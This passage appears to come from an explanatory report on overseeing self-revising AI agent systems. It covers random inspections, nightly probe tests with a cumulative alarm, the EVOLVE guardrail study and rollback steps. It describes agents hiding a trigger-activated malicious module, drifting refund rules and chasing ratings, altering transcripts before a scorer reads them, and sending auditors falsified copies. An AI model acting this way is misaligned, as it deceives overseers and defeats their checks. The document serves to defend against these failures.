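The simplest measure is to have the parent file a list of a subsystem's function, inputs, outputs and rules before creating it. This gives an auditor a baseline. But in the danger that Zhao describes, the parent conceals what the subsystem does. For example, a customer-service AI creates a module that supposedly answers programming questions but writes malicious code when it receives certain words. Such a parent would file a list that looks harmless. An auditor would therefore need to compare the list with the files that the subsystem actually loads, including its memory and tools, and the list would need updating after each approved revision.

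Zhao also wants the parent to activate low-level subsystems at random, read their raw output directly, bypassing the layers in between, and compare it with the filed list. Bypassing those layers is a good idea because it stops the coordinating agent from tidying up the refunds agent's work before the managers see it. But output reveals a rule only when a case triggers it. If the hidden module misbehaves on one request in 10,000, an inspector who reads 100 outputs has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The managers should therefore inspect the rules and memory as well as the output.

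Under a related proposal, each low-level subsystem sends a copy of its output to an independent audit system, with an identifier and the time. This would help if the coordinating agent altered a report on its way up. But the subsystem sends both the report and the copy, so a faulty or deceptive subsystem could send the auditor something different. It would be safer for the payment system to supply the copy. The coordinating agent gains from overpayments, so it also shouldn't run the auditor.

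The last proposal is to watch for "progressive right-asking", a gradual rise in requests for permission. In Zhao's example, a home assistant that controls the lights earns its owner's trust, gains control of the curtains and air conditioning, and then connects to outside services. When requests rise above a baseline, the parent stops granting them automatically. This is the only one of the four proposals that tracks how requests build up over time, and it could have caught the refunds agent's repeated requests about photos.

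But a count of requests is a crude measure, because the agent could ask once a month and still remove the photo requirement in five months. The managers should track the total freedom it has gained since January. They would still need another check for rules it changes without asking. Zhao also lists enough "positive output" among the conditions that could justify more permissions. For the refunds agent, this might mean good customer ratings, which it can earn by giving money away.

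### What random inspection can find

Random inspection has a useful property that Zhao does not work out: the managers can calculate how much of it they need. If a share p of a large number of rule sets is out of line, the chance that n random inspections find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2%, 149 random inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one agent that is out of line, which is a manageable number for a provider that runs separate refunds agents for thousands of shops. With only 500 shops, 10 of them out of line, 129 inspections would be enough if the inspector never chose the same shop twice. If all 500 agents load the same file, one inspection of that file covers all 500.

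In a sample of 149 rule sets, the inspector would find about three bad ones on average, and would then have to look for any others outside the sample.

A single shop needs a different calculation to work out how long a bad rule could last. If the refunds agent's rules have a 5% chance of inspection each day, the chance that a bad revision survives d days is 0.95ᵈ. This falls to about one half after 14 days, which could cost the shop $28,000 at $2,000 a day. The average wait is 20 days, and there is a 5% chance that the rule will survive for more than 58. Raising the daily chance of inspection to 20% would cut the 14 days to a little over three, but it would take four times the work.

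Both calculations assume that the inspector always recognises a fault. An inspector who recognises half of all faults would need 299 inspections instead of 149, and the even-odds point for a single bad revision would rise from 14 days to about 28. Even these figures are optimistic because they assume that inspections are independent, and an inspector who misunderstands the rule about items and orders today will probably misunderstand it tomorrow.

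The calculations also assume that the subsystem behaves the same during an inspection as at other times. Recent agents do not always do this. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Inspections should therefore be unpredictable, and the inspector should get the rules from the file store rather than from the agent.

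### Probe cases and a cumulative alarm

The managers can also test the refunds agent regularly on a fixed set of cases, often called probes. Suppose they choose 50 claims in January and write down the right decision for each. Every night, a program runs all 50 through a copy of the agent with its current rules and memory, and counts the decisions that differ from the managers' answers. Using a copy keeps the probes out of the working agent's memory.

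Language models vary a little from run to run, so some differences will appear even if nothing has changed. Suppose this happens on 1% of the probes, or one every two nights. An alarm for every difference would be useless, but an alarm that ignored small differences would miss slow drift. A running total avoids both problems:

new total = old total + tonight's differences − 1, but never less than 0.

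On a typical night without drift, the subtraction cancels the chance differences, but if the rules have drifted, the total tends to climb. Engineers call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and have used it since the 1950s to detect small changes in manufacturing.

The probes include five damaged-goods claims that have no photo, worth $15, $35, $55, $75 and $95. Under the January rules, the refunds agent should refuse all five. Suppose the coordinating agent now approves the first two requests to relax the photo requirement, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5.

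| Night | Change that day | Differences | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | No photo needed up to $20 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | None | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | None | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | No photo needed up to $40 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | None | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | None | 3 | 5 |

The alarm reaches a manager on the eighth night, after two of the five steps. Both steps count because the probes compare the agent's decisions with the January answers, which the coordinating agent's reviews don't do.

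This works only if the coordinating agent can't change the answers. If it updated them whenever it accepted a revision, the differences would disappear and the photo requirement could be lost as before. A manager who wants smaller claims to go through without a photo can change the answer to the $15 probe, and that decision should be recorded separately.

The threshold determines how soon the alarm sounds and how often it is false. The table gives averages for the 50 probes, assuming that chance differences are independent and that the total starts at zero when the rules change.

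| Alarm sounds when | Nights between false alarms | Delay if one probe changes | Delay if two probes change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three differences appear in one night | 72 | 11.6 nights | 2.6 nights |
| The running total reaches 3 | 183 | 6.6 nights | 2.3 nights |
| The running total reaches 5 | About 2,460 | 10.7 nights | 3.6 nights |

The running total with a threshold of 3 is better on every measure than an alarm based on a single night. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms from two a year to one in almost seven years, but delays detection of a change in one probe by about four nights. Those four nights could cost $8,000, at up to $2,000 a night, which is far more than a few hours spent on a false alarm. The refunds shop should probably choose the lower threshold, but a provider with 1,000 agents might not, because at that threshold it would get more than five false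 alarms a night.

Probes detect only the changes they test for. None of the damage claims would reveal that the agent had begun offering refunds to people who asked where their parcel was. The managers need a probe for that too, and should add one after each new kind of failure. They should also keep the probes secret, like the gate's unseen claims.

### When the safety checks themselves change

The probes and the gate stay the same until a manager changes them. Some designers want safety checks to revise themselves, because new dangers appear faster than people can write checks for them. Such checks may drift along with the rules they are supposed to guard.

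In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system called EVOLVE. When EVOLVE receives a risky request, a language model writes a small program, called a guardrail tool, to detect that kind of risk. The system looks for a similar tool in its library and merges the two. It runs the result in isolation, and then an auditing model checks it for ten common security weaknesses, such as writing private data to a log. If the tool fails, the language model repairs it and the auditor checks it again, up to three times. EVOLVE adds a tool to the library only if it passes.

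EVOLVE told safe actions from unsafe ones better than four other systems, with a higher F1 score in all 12 comparisons across three sets of tests and four language models. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses dangers or raises false alarms. EVOLVE scored between about 0.87 and 0.92.

More important for a parent system, some of the new safety tools were themselves unsafe. With two of the models, an average of more than 20% of the tools had at least one of the ten weaknesses, although the instructions had told the model to avoid them. Auditing and repairing the tools cut this share from 44.8% to 8.2% in one group of programming tasks, and from 15.9% to 1.9% in one group of finance tasks.

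Security researchers who had not worked on EVOLVE then checked samples by hand. They found weaknesses in 86 of 360 tools before repair and in 26 of another 360 afterwards, which supports the claim that the repairs worked. But the auditing model had missed six of those 26, so an audited library can still contain flawed tools.

The auditor's instructions also limit it to errors in the code's logic and the ten weaknesses. The auditor is a separate request to the same kind of language model that writes the tools, so the two may miss the same errors. Yang and colleagues describe no test of whether a merged tool still catches everything the old one caught.

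One of their examples shows why such a test matters. The original tool flags the request "show me the confidential report" if the agent opens the file with the command "less". The improved tool first looks for words such as "read", "open" and "cat", and treats the action as safe if it finds none. That list omits "less", so the same request now gets through. The new version has many more patterns and looks stricter, but it misses a case that the original caught, much as the refunds agent lost an exception when it rewrote its instructions. A fixed set of probes would detect the loss if it included that request.

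It is also unclear how much the audit contributes to the system's performance. The reported ablation tests remove the risk analysis and the merging of tools, but not the auditor. In a separate test, the finished library raised a model's accuracy from 62.7% to 78.2%. But EVOLVE had built that library while working through the same 252 cases, so the gain on new cases could be smaller.

Yang and colleagues also don't describe a way to withdraw a tool once it is in the library. If the faulty version above were later merged with other tools, its gap could spread to them. A parent system that lets its checks evolve needs the same records, probes and ways to roll back changes for the checks as for the rules.

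### Rolling back a bad rule

Suppose an inspector discovers that the refunds agent has been issuing one refund per item for a week. Changing the sentence back is the easiest part of the repair. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. **Stop new revisions.** The managers close the gate to new proposals and stop agents from copying rules or saving lasting notes. They also send every refund for an order with several items to a person. Before changing anything else, they copy the current rules, memory and logs, since a later investigation will need them.
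2. **Find the inheritors.** The revision record shows that the gift-card agent copied the rule. Because the record may be incomplete, the managers also test every agent with the case of the three jackets. An agent that pays $240 without approval has the rule in some form, even if the wording is different.
3. **Restore the rules.** The managers put back "one order counts as one refund" in all the affected agents while copying is still off, so that none can pick up the bad version from another. The restored agents get only what remains of the day's budget.
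4. **Clear what grew out of the bad rule.** The refunds agent may have saved a note that splitting an order closes a return quickly, or written a tool that splits payments automatically. Either could bring the old behaviour back under the restored rule. If a model has been trained on that week's cases, the managers also need to return to an earlier model or retrain it without them.
5. **Deal with the effects outside the system.** The managers list every order on which split refunds came to more than $100, and a person reviews each one. Many claims will be valid and need only a late approval. For the others, the shop has to decide whether to ask for the money back.
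6. **Test again.** The restored agents must pass the full set of probes, including the three jackets. The managers then reopen the gate and inspect the agents more often for a few weeks.

The fourth step is easy to neglect because the rules already look right. But bad behaviour can return after its traces are gone, as it did when OpenAI erased its agents' message board. If the refunds agent still earns higher ratings for splitting refunds, it may learn the same rule again from its next few cases, so the managers would also have to change the score.

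The managers must also decide how far back to go. Returning to the version before the bad revision removes every later change, including good ones, and returning to the January baseline removes even more. With complete records, they can restore the older version and put the later revisions back one at a time. They should first test each one with the restored rule, because a revision that worked well alongside one refund per item may not work without it.

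### When rollback does harm

An older version is safer only if it still suits the world and the rest of the system. Suppose that after the bad revision, the shop fixed a flaw that had let customers claim twice for the same parcel. Restoring last week's files would stop the split refunds but bring back the flaw. The managers would do better to correct the one rule and keep the repair.

An old rule can also fail because something else has changed. If the courier now sends its reports in a new format, last month's program may be unable to read them and may reject every claim. If a rule was updated to comply with a new law, restoring the old version could make the shop break that law.

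If the managers restore the old rules while the refunds agent is halfway through a return, the agent may lose its record of having refunded a jacket and refund it again. They should let each open refund finish or hand it to a person. Customers may also have accepted an offer under the new rule, and the shop might have to honour it even though it was a mistake.

Automatic rollback increases these risks when the alarm is false. With the threshold set at 3, the probes would trigger about two unnecessary rollbacks a year, each of which could remove useful revisions. A safer automatic response is to stop new revisions and refer large or unusual refunds to a person for review until a manager has looked at the evidence. Customers with valid claims would wait longer, so the shop needs someone available to make the decision.

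The managers can find many of these problems in advance by practising on a copy of the system. They could plant a bad rule, let two agents inherit it, and time how long the staff take to remove every trace. If a note or a copied tool still contains the rule afterwards, the revision record doesn't list everything that inherited it.
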